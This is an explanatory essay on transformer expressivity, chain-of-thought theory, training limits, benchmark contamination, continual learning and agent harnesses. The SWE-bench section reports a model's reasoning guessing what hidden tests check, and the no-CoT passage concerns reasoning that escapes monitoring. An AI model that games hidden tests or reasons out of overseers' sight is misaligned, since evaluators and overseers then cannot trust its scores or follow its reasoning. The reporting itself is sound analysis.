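In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) find the same structure in more useful tasks, such as following a chess game, running a computer program, or tracking who holds which coin in a story. They call these state-tracking problems.

### AC0, TC0 and PTIME

Theorists describe these limits with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that take in and put out 0s and 1s. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a method for inputs of every length is a family of circuits, one for each length n. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey what researchers have proved about transformers in terms of three classes of problem:

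- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve at a depth that stays the same for every n. The number of gates can grow only polynomially, for example as n³, but each AND or OR gate can have any number of inputs.
- TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. These gates make it possible to count.
- PTIME contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in a polynomial number of steps. Sorting a list and finding the shortest route between two towns are both in PTIME.

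AC0 is smaller than TC0, because AC0 circuits cannot compute a majority. TC0 lies within PTIME, but nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller. Between them is NC1, the class of problems solved by circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth can grow with the logarithm of n. The five-cup problem is among the hardest in NC1, so if TC0 circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in NC1. The belief that no shortcut exists is the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

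The main results depend on how many steps the model writes for an input of n tokens:

| Written steps | What the transformer can compute | Type of attention |
|---|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC0 | Softmax |
| About n | At most what a Turing machine can do in about n² steps | Averaging hard attention |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in PTIME | Averaging hard attention |
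| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute | Softmax |

All four rows assume a fixed number of layers and about log n bits of numerical precision. Averaging hard attention gives equal weight to the positions with the highest score and ignores the others. It makes proofs easier, but only softmax is in wide use.

The proof for the first row converts the network into a circuit. A circuit of fixed depth can do the arithmetic in one layer of the network, and stacking a fixed number of these circuits gives another circuit of fixed depth. The circuit needs majority gates because the averages in attention require adding up n numbers. If the precision also stays fixed as n grows, the transformer can solve only problems in AC0, so it can't determine whether the light is on once the list of flips is long enough.

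### How writing helps

Each token the model writes is fed back as input, so the next pass can build on it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer can imitate any circuit of T gates in T written steps by writing the output of one gate at a time. Their result covers softmax attention at fixed precision, but allows different weights for each input length.

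Imitating a Turing machine takes more work, because a transformer has no tape. Instead, it writes a history that records the symbol written, the direction of the move and the new state at each step. Suppose the machine starts on square 0, writes 1 and moves right, writes 0 and moves right, then writes 1 and moves left. To find the symbol the machine reads next, the transformer adds up the moves, +1 + 1 − 1, which puts the machine on square 1. It then looks up the latest step taken on that square, which is the second, when the machine wrote 0.

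Proofs of this kind depend on details of the architecture. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves the softmax result in the last row of the table. Its construction handles arbitrary inputs only if the position encoding represents the distance between tokens. Otherwise, it works only for restricted inputs, such as strings of a single repeated symbol.

Experiments with small transformers agree with the theory. Li and colleagues trained them to combine rearrangements of five numbers and name one number in the result. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, the same as guessing. With written steps, even shallow models solved the task. Training with written steps also gives a model more information. To test whether this explained the improvement, they trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without being able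 to write them down and read them back. These models still failed. Earlier work had found that models do no better when they write a row of dots before answering. Li and colleagues explain that the dots take as many tokens as the working would but contain no intermediate results.

Merrill and colleagues measured how many layers a network needs to track the state of five objects with more than 90% accuracy. The number rose with the length of the sequence for transformers and for Mamba, a newer architecture that reads text more sequentially. A simple recurrent network, which updates a stored state after every token, needed only one layer at every length they tested. Transformers also needed more layers for longer sequences on an easier task that does have a fixed-depth solution in TC0. Either transformers can't express that solution, or training has trouble finding it.

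Fixed depth is therefore a design choice, made largely for speed. A recurrent network gets one more serial step with each token, but it is harder to run in parallel. Merrill and colleagues also modified a state-space model, the family that includes Mamba, so that each input could change the stored state more flexibly. The modified model learned the task in one layer and could still run in parallel, though they left open whether it would work in large language models. *M²RNN* (2026) argues for returning to recurrent designs because chess and program tracking lie "strictly outside" what transformers can express. This is true only for a single pass, and only if TC0 and NC1 differ.

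### One long attempt or many short ones

When one pass is too shallow, running the model many times and taking a majority vote can be a very poor substitute for a longer chain of thought. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a task in which the model gets a list of links between points and must say which of two destinations is connected to the start. Assuming that TC0 doesn't contain every problem solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory, the paper proves that one chain of polynomial length can solve the task, while a vote over any polynomial number of very short chains does little better than chance.

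The paper also analyses a simplified model in which each written step is a query that reveals the neighbours of one point. If the points form two separate paths, each 20 links long, 19 queries always find the answer. With nine or fewer, any method is right exactly half the time, so voting across attempts can't help. Experiments with a small transformer and a 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar pattern. In some ranges, a slightly shorter chain of thought needed many more parallel attempts to reach the same accuracy.

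The price of running a model on a reasoning problem depends partly on whether the work can be done in parallel. Separate short attempts can be processed in the same batch, as on the chips running Mistral Large 4, but the steps of a single long chain have to run in sequence.

### How far the theorems apply to real models

The claim that transformers can't track five cups in one pass depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. No one has proved even that TC0 differs from PTIME, though few theorists expect them to be equal. The claim also concerns the worst case, so a model could answer most lists of swaps correctly and still fail on some. And it is asymptotic, meaning that any given transformer fails beyond some list length, but the theorem doesn't give that length.

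Chen, Peng and Wu proved a limit in 2024 that needs no unproved conjecture. It concerns another task that requires a series of dependent steps, and it applies to a transformer with L layers once the prompt reaches

n* = B^(2^(4L)) tokens,

where B is the number of attention heads times the size of each head times the bits of precision. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculates n* for three real models. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, B is 57,344 and L is 28, which makes n* about 10 to the power of 10^34.4. The number of digits in n* is itself about 25 million billion billion billion. No machine could hold such a prompt, so the theorem rules out nothing that the model will ever face.

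*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no single transformer with fixed precision is Turing-complete, even with chain of thought. This is compatible with the result of Jiang and colleagues, who let precision grow with the length of the input. At fixed precision, position encodings eventually repeat and small attention weights round down to zero. If a chip stored the attention weights in the common 16-bit format FP16, a position that attended equally to 40 million tokens would receive nothing from any of them.

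Qiao and colleagues show that, even at unlimited precision, changing any one token except the last in a long input of n tokens changes the model's output by at most C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n, where L is the number of layers and C depends on the model. This bound approaches zero as n grows, so the model's confidence in answers that depend on a single token must also fall. They consider this relevant to practice, but with 64 layers and C equal to 1, the bound doesn't drop below 1 until n reaches about 10¹⁶². Models may well fail on much shorter inputs, but this theorem doesn't show that they do.

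*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) uses the five-object problem as its test because of the theorem, but warns that an asymptotic bound doesn't establish why a model makes errors on inputs of finite length. It adds that trained models learn shortcuts that work at the input lengths they were trained on but fail at longer ones. A model that loses track of the ball after 50 swaps has probably learned one of these shortcuts, since 64 layers are more than enough for a method that works.

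### Measuring what models do without written reasoning

Researchers can also measure how much a real model achieves when it has to answer immediately. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff extended earlier work by Ryan Greenblatt. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks that include mathematics, programming and factual knowledge, using prompts and restricted answer formats to stop the models from reasoning in writing. For each model, they fitted a curve to its success rate against the time people need for each question. The model's time horizon is the time at which this curve crosses 50%.

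GPT-5.5's horizon was about 3 minutes. Horizons had doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval 167 to 691). An earlier study by the research organisation METR had found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models could reason in writing. Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to the period after GPT-4, when most progress came from written reasoning. If the trend continues, horizons will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. The researchers want companies to track the horizon because nobody can monitor reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

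Three minutes of human work is hard to translate into layers. A person may spend most of that time on steps that a network can do in parallel, or on recalling something the network can retrieve immediately. Ward and colleagues therefore used a second measure, the fewest tokens of reasoning that OpenAI's older model o3-mini needed to solve the same question. GPT-5.5 reached about 1,500 tokens on this measure, which means it could solve questions without written reasoning that o3-mini needed a page or two of working to solve.

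For some benchmarks, the human times behind these figures are estimates by another model, Claude Opus 4.7, but the trend changed little when the researchers used only questions with measured human times. Some questions test memory more than reasoning, which could raise the horizon. But models trained to reason at length may do badly when forced to answer at once, so the researchers regard their result as a lower bound.

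Kurtulush compared direct answers with chain of thought in three small models. On two mathematics benchmarks, chain of thought raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points. On two benchmarks of mostly factual and science questions, it added 0 to 4.6 points. The table gives results for the largest model, Qwen-2.5-32B, on school arithmetic problems, grouped by the number of calculations per problem.

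| Calculations needed | Direct answer | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 98% |
| 2–3 | 54% | 95% |
| 4–6 | 18% | 92% |
| 7 or more | 7% | 93% |

Memorised answers probably don't explain the gap, because chain of thought still added 60 to 65 points when Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the problems.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth, though, because the models with chain of thought also did far more computation. Direct answers to the arithmetic problems were limited to 32 tokens, while the chains could have 2,048. Kurtulush acknowledges this, and says the gains on factual questions may be small partly because test questions were in the training data, which would leave little to improve. The last row of the table contains only 14 problems. On a programming benchmark, the effect of chain of thought ranged from a gain of 23 points for the largest model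 to a loss of 29 for the smallest, which Kurtulush can't explain.

Kurtulush also assigns the benchmarks to complexity classes, treating arithmetic problems as among the hardest in PTIME and placing factual questions in TC0. But these classes describe how difficulty grows with input length, and the arithmetic problems typically need only two to eight steps. Qwen-2.5-32B has 64 layers, so the theorems don't rule out that it could solve all of them in one pass. The experiment is good evidence that these models need to write out steps to calculate, but the cause may be what they learned during training.

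### Tokens and the context window

Before a transformer processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens. The network receives a number identifying each token, not the letters in it. If "strawberry" is a single token, the model can count the r's only if it learned that token's spelling in training. Writing the word out letter by letter makes each letter a separate token that attention can pick out, so written steps help here too.

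The format of a task can also change how hard it is. Merrill and colleagues prove that following a chess game is as hard as the five-cup problem when each move lists only its starting and finishing squares. The usual notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier.

Tokenisers are a design choice, and engineers could give the model single characters instead. But attention compares every pair of positions, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length. At about four characters per token, reading characters would mean 16 times as many comparisons for the same text. Long context windows require a lot of computation for the same reason. A layer that reads a million tokens compares about 500 billion pairs, and doubling the length would quadruple that number.

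Relevant text can also be hard to pick out in a very long window. Suppose one token scores 10 points higher than each of the others. Among 1,000 tokens it gets 96% of the attention weight, but among a million it gets only 2%, because the many small weights add up. Its lead would have to grow to about 17 points to restore its share. This suggests one reason why performance can fall well before the window is full. It isn't a firm limit, because a trained model may learn to produce larger leads or to use several layers to narrow its search.

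### Memory outside the model

Text beyond the context window has no effect on the model unless the software running the model puts it back in. Proofs of Turing-completeness often avoid this limit by assuming a window or a precision that grows with the input. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that such proofs describe a family of models, with a bigger one for each longer input, while a company deploys one model with a fixed window. They argue that what the deployed system can compute depends on how the software manages the context, and they compare several ways of doing this.

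If the harness summarises old text whenever the window fills up, everything the system remembers while it works has to fit in that window. A million-token window holds roughly 2 megabytes. This is enough for many tasks, but the window's size is fixed, so the system can't solve problems whose memory needs keep growing with the input. *Position* calls this constant-space computation.

A harness can do better by treating the text as a queue. The model reads the tokens at the front, then the harness removes the first one and adds the model's new token to the end. The queue stays as long as the original input, so the system's memory is proportional to the input. With external storage that can grow without limit, a system can be Turing-complete. Qiao and colleagues prove this for an agent made of fixed-precision transformers, a memory and simple tools. A Turing machine has the same structure, with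 a finite table of rules and an endless tape.

In practice, it is more useful to ask how much a system can compute within given limits. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) restates earlier proofs in terms of the running time and memory of the Turing machines that each transformer can imitate. By this measure, even a finite disk helps a great deal, since a terabyte holds about 500,000 times as much as the million-token window.

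### What Turing-completeness says about generality

Hassabis argued that foundation models are general because they are approximate Turing machines. The proofs give this some support if the model can write steps and store them. They also answer the objection that transformers can never carry out long serial calculations because a single pass is too shallow.

But a system can be Turing-complete without being intelligent, as with the home computer from 1982. Cui and colleagues point out that any system whose harness can run Python programs is Turing-complete, whatever model it contains. The model could just copy the user's message into the Python interpreter, as long as the user wrote the programs.

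The theorems also don't account for practical running time. A method that takes n³ steps is in PTIME, but for an input of 1,000 tokens it could require a billion written steps. At 60 tokens per second, that would take more than six months, and the text would be a thousand times longer than a million-token window. A conventional program could do a billion simple steps in seconds.

The weights in these proofs also carry out every step perfectly, because mathematicians chose them to do so. If a trained model followed each swap of the cups correctly 99.9% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get through 1,000 swaps without a mistake only 37% of the time, and through 10,000 almost never.

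## Training: what a model learns of what it could express

Mathematicians can choose a model's weights in a proof, but training has to find them by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to reduce the model's error. An architecture can therefore express many functions that training never finds from the available data. Of the functions that training does find, the model performs only some reliably across all wordings and lengths of input.

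### Parity: possible to express, hard to learn

The light that someone keeps switching on and off illustrates the first gap. If 1 stands for a flip and 0 for leaving the switch alone, the task is to tell whether the number of 1s is odd or even, a function theorists call parity. Some transformer weights can compute it, but *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) points out that earlier constructions rely on design choices that ordinary gradient training cannot use, such as a position encoding that depends on the length of the whole input. Trained transformers do badly at parity. Older recurrent networks learn it easily and can handle longer inputs than those they were trained on, according to *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024).

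In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) study the problem through sensitivity, the number of single-bit changes to an input that would change the answer. Changing any bit of an input always changes its parity, but in a majority vote it can change the result only when the count is close. The figures for five-bit inputs are as follows.

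| Function | Inputs where no single change matters | Changes that matter, on average | Does training find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority: are there more 1s than 0s? | 12 of 32 | 1.9 of 5 | Yes |
| First: is the first bit a 1? | 0 of 32 | 1 of 5 | Yes, at moderate lengths |
| Parity: is the number of 1s even? | 0 of 32 | 5 of 5 | No |

The last column describes their experiments, which used various input lengths. They also prove that, when inputs are long enough, a transformer with random weights almost certainly has some inputs where no single change matters. With L layers and vectors of D numbers, there are at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) such inputs of length N. For 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, that is about N⁵⁹. Parity has no such inputs, so the weights that compute it at every length take up no volume in the space of possible weights, just as a line takes up no area on a page.

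This theorem can't fully explain what happens in practice, because it also rules out First for long enough inputs, and transformers learn First without trouble at moderate lengths. The difference at those lengths is probably how many changes to the input affect the output. The trained networks in the experiments still tended towards functions that few changes affect.

Gradient descent also gets very little guidance on parity. Suppose the light depends on 20 of 40 switches, and the learner has to work out from examples which of about 138 billion possible sets is the right one. A guess that includes all but one of the right switches still predicts the light correctly only half the time, so the average error doesn't show that the guess is nearly right. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that training on averaged gradients has this difficulty,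 though it notes that gradient training that exploits individual examples can succeed in theory.

The examples contain enough information to solve the task. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, needs only about as many examples as there are switches. Written intermediate steps also make the task learnable, because training can correct the error in each step separately.

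### From short problems to long ones

A model with the right weights can follow any number of cup swaps by writing out its steps, but training on short lists of swaps may not produce those weights. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the outcome depends on the puzzle's structure.

They analyse a one-layer transformer that learns from written solutions to short problems. One kind of problem resembles a dial with six positions, where exactly one turn takes the dial from any position to any other. The other kind resembles the five cups, where 24 of the 120 possible rearrangements take a ball from position 2 to position 5. The model learns to solve both kinds. It can then solve dial problems much longer than those it trained on, but it can solve cup problems only up to a fixed multiple of the training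 length.

The reason is where the model's attention goes. At each step the model has to pick out the current state and the next move. In the dial puzzle, training concentrates attention sharply on those two items, but in the cup puzzle some attention weight stays on other moves in the list.

Self-training can teach a model to solve longer problems. The model writes solutions to problems twice as long as the ones it has mastered, trains on those solutions, and repeats. Starting from 8 swaps, seven rounds of doubling would reach 1,024. In the experiments, after several rounds the model did as well on the cup puzzle as on the dial. The network was tiny and the task artificial, and the doubling works only because the model is still accurate at twice its previous length, since otherwise it would be training on its own mistakes.

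### Knowing how, and getting it right every time

*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes a strict measure of reliability called the zero-error horizon. It is the largest problem size up to which the model answers every problem correctly, with a fixed prompt and no randomness in its output. For multiplication, a horizon of 99 means the model correctly multiplies all 9,801 pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 99.

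A model can be very accurate and still have a short horizon, because rare errors add up over many problems just as they do over a long series of cup swaps. The horizon is more useful for judging software that makes payments without supervision, while average accuracy is more useful to someone who checks every answer.

Errors also tend to cluster. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes areas where a model is highly competent and others where it makes many errors, and notes that small changes in phrasing, length or formatting can flip a result unpredictably. It cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. A model that performs well on average can therefore be hard to use, because people can't easily tell which tasks it will do well.

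### What the training signal reaches

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current capabilities "jagged". Leading systems match experts on exams in law and chemistry but fail at some basic tasks, do worse in languages that are rare in their training data, and struggle with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems. Much of this unevenness arises because training provides more signal for some tasks than for others.

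Text gives a dense signal. In basic training the model predicts every token, so a document of 10,000 tokens supplies nearly 10,000 corrections. The model gets the most practice on subjects that people write about a lot.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each result, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This suits mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, and coding, where it can run tests. But an attempt of 10,000 tokens may get only one verdict, right or wrong. If the model solves a problem once in 10 attempts, a batch of 64 will almost certainly contain a success. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of such batches will contain a success, so the model usually learns nothing from that problem.

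These rewards matter more than they used to. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, often built from artificial reinforcement-learning tasks, have begun to use as much computation as basic training, or more. But many kinds of work have no such checker. Career advice, for example, can't be checked with a test suite, and its results may take years to appear.

For open-ended tasks, developers often use a reward model, a network that scores answers according to people's preferences. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied both the training questions and the type of reward. Training on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved performance at mathematics almost as much as RLVR on mathematics did, so some of the gain probably comes from bringing out skills the model already had. But the experiments used small models and did not cover long tasks with tools.

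*Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) supports this interpretation. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning, problem by problem, and found no fundamentally new knowledge beyond what was in the original model's outputs. A method that rewards only successful attempts can improve a model only if the model already succeeds sometimes. Reinforcement learning can still make a large practical difference by raising a system's success rate from, say, one in ten, which is usually too low to be useful, to nine in ten.

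Some gaps can close quickly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) charts tasks on which people keep an advantage, but one of its comparisons uses scores from 2023, and it notes that agents have improved since. The chart also includes household tasks for robots, for which training data is much scarcer.

### How far reinforcement learning carries over

If practice in one subject improved every other, the lack of checkers would matter less. The evidence shows some transfer, mostly between related skills.

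*REASONING GYM* (2025) trained models on one category of generated puzzles and tested them on others. Practice on algorithmic tasks raised algebra scores by 29.1% and geometry scores by 22.3%. Practice on games raised algebra scores by 21.8%, even though the models stayed poor at the games. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), by contrast, training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often reduced coding performance. After training on code, the model sometimes formatted its answers to other questions so rigidly that the graders could not extract them, so some of the drop in its scores probably reflects presentation more than reasoning.

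How much training on one subject helps with another also depends on which one the model was trained on. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained separate models on mathematics, code, database queries and general questions, then calculated how well each could be guaranteed to do on the other three subjects. Nine of the twelve pairings beat the original model. Training on mathematics raised the guarantee for general questions by 25.9 points, the largest gain, while training on database queries lowered the guarantee for mathematics by 4 points.

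The best recent evidence for broad training comes from coding agents. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports training an existing model, Kimi K2.7 Code, by reinforcement learning on 1,700 tasks written by experts. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points, including under two harnesses not used in training. One benchmark required builds lasting several hours, much longer than anything in training, and the model went from completing 1 of 20 to completing 5. Luck could account for part of that gain because the sample is small.

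So the model learned something more general from the 1,700 tasks than how to do those tasks. But all six benchmarks tested coding or closely related work at a computer, and the model's behaviour changed in ways that the training tasks and reward favoured. The experiments don't show how much the same training would help with negotiating a contract or running a hospital ward.

### When the test was in the training data

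A model may also score high because its training data included the answers. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, became a standard measure of coding ability. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem gives the model a bug report and the code from before a human fixed the bug. Hidden tests check that the model's change fixes the bug and breaks nothing else.

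OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Engineers had audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name that the problem never mentioned, and others checked for fixes that the description left out.

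That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A programmer who failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best models' scores had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so they were already close to that.

A model that has seen the original fix can pass tests that a better programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django, the web framework involved, had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and a guess that the hidden tests would check for it. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the apparent progress over six months.

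OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem. From one task's identifier alone, Gemini gave the wording of the problem and the line numbers of its fix. The models had therefore seen some of the material, but their answers don't measure how many points the exposure added to their scores. The benchmark's faulty tests also lower scores, so a score of 80% could understate or overstate a model's skill.

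Epoch AI's independent page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels it "Flawed". OpenAI had recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of exposure. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

Newly written problems give better evidence of general skill until they enter the training data. Four of the six benchmarks in the Kimi experiment were released after the researchers collected their training tasks, though the original model might still have seen related material.

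### Why the weights stay frozen

A deployed model can learn a company's refund rules from its context, but it keeps them only while the harness supplies the text. Developers could in principle update the weights after every conversation, but they have good reasons not to.

Training a neural network on a new task can overwrite what it learned earlier, because the same weights store many different things. This is called catastrophic forgetting. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the website Transformer, notes that researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago and that it still affects large language models. The article contrasts these models with the brain, where the hippocampus quickly stores new memories with little overlap and the neocortex changes slowly.

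Another reason to keep a model's weights fixed is the cost of testing it again after each change. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact file of weights, so they no longer describe the model once that file changes. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart, an engineer at the company, says that modern AI "relies on static weights to build trust". A model that kept learning could come to behave differently for each user.

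Larger context windows postpone the problem. *TFGN* (2026) puts the largest at 2 to 10 million tokens, which is enough for many collections of documents. But developers update their main models on roughly a trillion tokens of new text, which would fill 100,000 windows of 10 million tokens each.

### Learning from notes

The usual workaround is to leave the weights unchanged and keep notes. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this on 97 simulated customer requests to a bank. In all conditions, the agent could search about 700 policy documents and tried each request four times. After each attempt, an agent with memory could write down one rule of the form "when this happens, do that" and search its rules during later attempts.

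With Mistral Large, telling the agent only whether it had succeeded raised its success rate to 1.6 times the rate without memory. Also showing it the correct actions after each failure raised its success rate to 2.6 times the rate without memory, and the agent then solved 22 of the 84 requests it had never managed without memory. Corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. Each model also did better when it read the other's notes.

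But the agents met the same requests again, so the corrections gave them the answers to problems they were about to repeat. Having those answers is useful in a bank, where the same request may come up every day, but success on repeated requests is weak evidence that the agents became better at banking in general. The feedback was also always accurate, unlike customers' feedback. The researchers work for a company that makes memory software.

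Notes also deteriorate. Tablan and colleagues cite earlier work in which summarising old context lost 60% of its facts and dropped some instructions about how to behave, without any indication that they were missing.

### Changing the weights after release

Researchers who want a model to keep learning through changes to its weights have tried several remedies for forgetting. Some mix old examples into the training, some slow changes to weights that earlier tasks depend on, and some add capacity for new skills. Google's Nested Learning updates different parts of a network at different speeds. According to IBM, the Nested Learning prototype, Hope, did better than a standard transformer on tests of language and common-sense reasoning, but Goodhart says the results do not solve forgetting.

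In November 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois and five other US universities reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited some of them itself. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports a best result of a rise from 57.2% to 63.8% on held-out mathematics problems. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller versions of the model made no edit or damaged themselves. Continual learning requires lasting changes to the weights, and each change must also build on the last without spoiling it.

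### More training or a different method

Some researchers expect the current approach to close most of these gaps. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be less difficult than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution to it in 2026, according to Transformer. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning by changing the weights may be closer than people commonly assume.

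The transfer results are the best support for this view. If training on 1,700 tasks can improve a model's work under unfamiliar harnesses, a much wider range of training environments should leave fewer tasks that are entirely new. Self-training suggests models can sometimes extend their own range without new human examples. Better use of notes may also cover much of what people learn on the job. Still, the prototypes from Google and Illinois fall well short of what Douglas predicted.

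Others think a basic component is missing. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would not be solved in the next few years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* describes an alternative that Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik proposed in March 2026. One part of their system would learn by observing and another by acting, while a third would decide what to pay attention to and when to switch between observing and acting. Today, engineers make those decisions when they collect data and design the training. The proposal is a design inspired by child development, so it is more an argument for building such a system than evidence that one would work.

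Genewein and colleagues take a position between the two. They report a fairly broad consensus that today's approach, which ends in a frozen model, is not enough for human-level AGI. But they expect the missing pieces, including continual learning, to come from developing that approach further, and they reserve "paradigm shift" for more radical changes, such as an entirely new architecture or optimisation method.

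Parity only weakly supports the case for a new method. It shows that gradient descent can miss a simple function that the examples fully determine, but writing out the steps fixes this without replacing gradient descent. Frozen weights are a harder problem for the first camp, because varied training before release can't include what happens at a particular company afterwards. Notes can supply a refund limit or the name of the person who approves exceptions. They work much less well for a skill like reading X-rays, which depends on thousands of fine distinctions that nobody has put into words.

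A direct test would be to give a system a month of work in an unfamiliar job, let it keep any notes, and then set it new tasks of the same kind. If it improved about as much as a person does in a month, frozen weights would matter much less than Patel and Sutskever think.

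## Software interfaces: one model, different scores

A model's weights stay the same after release, but its results depend on the harness, the software that feeds it inputs and carries out its actions. Researchers measure this effect by changing the harness and keeping the model fixed. In one comparison the score rose from 63% to almost 100%, while in others the change had no measurable effect.

### What a harness does at each step

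At each step, the harness gives the model text that usually opens with instructions and descriptions of the available tools. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this opening at 16,600 tokens in Anthropic's Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness for coding. The harness's designers also choose how much of each result the model sees, such as a whole file or only 100 lines.

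As the conversation grows, the harness has to shorten it by deleting the oldest text, replacing long outputs with short placeholders, or having the model write a summary, which engineers call compaction. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, compared five policies for doing this, with context windows of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Managing the context helped most in small windows, mainly because runs no longer ended when the text overflowed. A tool for recovering deleted outputs didn't improve accuracy because the models rarely used it.

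The harness also determines which commands the model can use. Some harnesses offer only a shell, a program that runs typed commands, while others add separate tools for searching, reading and editing.

Finally, a harness has to handle failed actions. The one that Fan and colleagues built returns the error to the model as an ordinary result, so the run continues. After each edit to a Python file, it checks for mistakes such as undefined names and reports them immediately. If the model keeps repeating the same command, the harness adds a reminder.

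### One bug, three interfaces

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) showed early on how much these choices can matter. One of its examples is a 3,093-line file for solving equations in whole numbers. The program puts some equations in a category without checking that all their powers are the same.

With a bare prompt, a keyword search picks out files that resemble the bug report, and the model has to write the whole fix in one reply. It can't run the program or open other files, so it fails if the search missed the right one.

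With a plain shell, the model can explore the project and test its fix. But printing this file would take perhaps 30,000 tokens, about a quarter of the context window of GPT-4 Turbo, the study's main model. To change several lines, the model has to rewrite the file or write an awkward substitution command. Neither method shows what changed, so a misplaced bracket may go undetected until the program crashes.

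SWE-agent's search lists at most 50 results and prompts the model to narrow its query if there are more. Opening a file shows 100 numbered lines. One command replaces a range of lines, such as 404 to 407, and displays the new version. A syntax checker rejects edits that would introduce syntax errors. The model can then run a script to check whether the bug is fixed.

Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 bugs, then changed parts of SWE-agent one at a time.

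| Interface | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Bare prompt with retrieved files | 2.7% |
| Plain shell | 11.0% |
| SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| SWE-agent without its editing command | 10.3% |
| SWE-agent showing search results one at a time | 12.0% |
| SWE-agent showing whole files | 12.7% |
| SWE-agent showing 30 lines at a time | 14.3% |
| SWE-agent without the syntax checker | 15.0% |
| SWE-agent without its search commands | 15.7% |

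Letting the model explore and run code quadrupled its success rate, and the purpose-built interface raised it by another 7 percentage points. (The paper's headline gain of 10.7 points compares SWE-agent with a shell whose prompt included no worked example.) Showing search results one at a time, as many text editors do for people, was worse than having no search commands. The model tended to step through every match until it ran out of money or context.

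The syntax checker helped because errors led to more errors. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but that fell to 57.2% after one failure. Some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten identical runs on a related benchmark differed by up to 6 points.

### Stronger models and simpler harnesses

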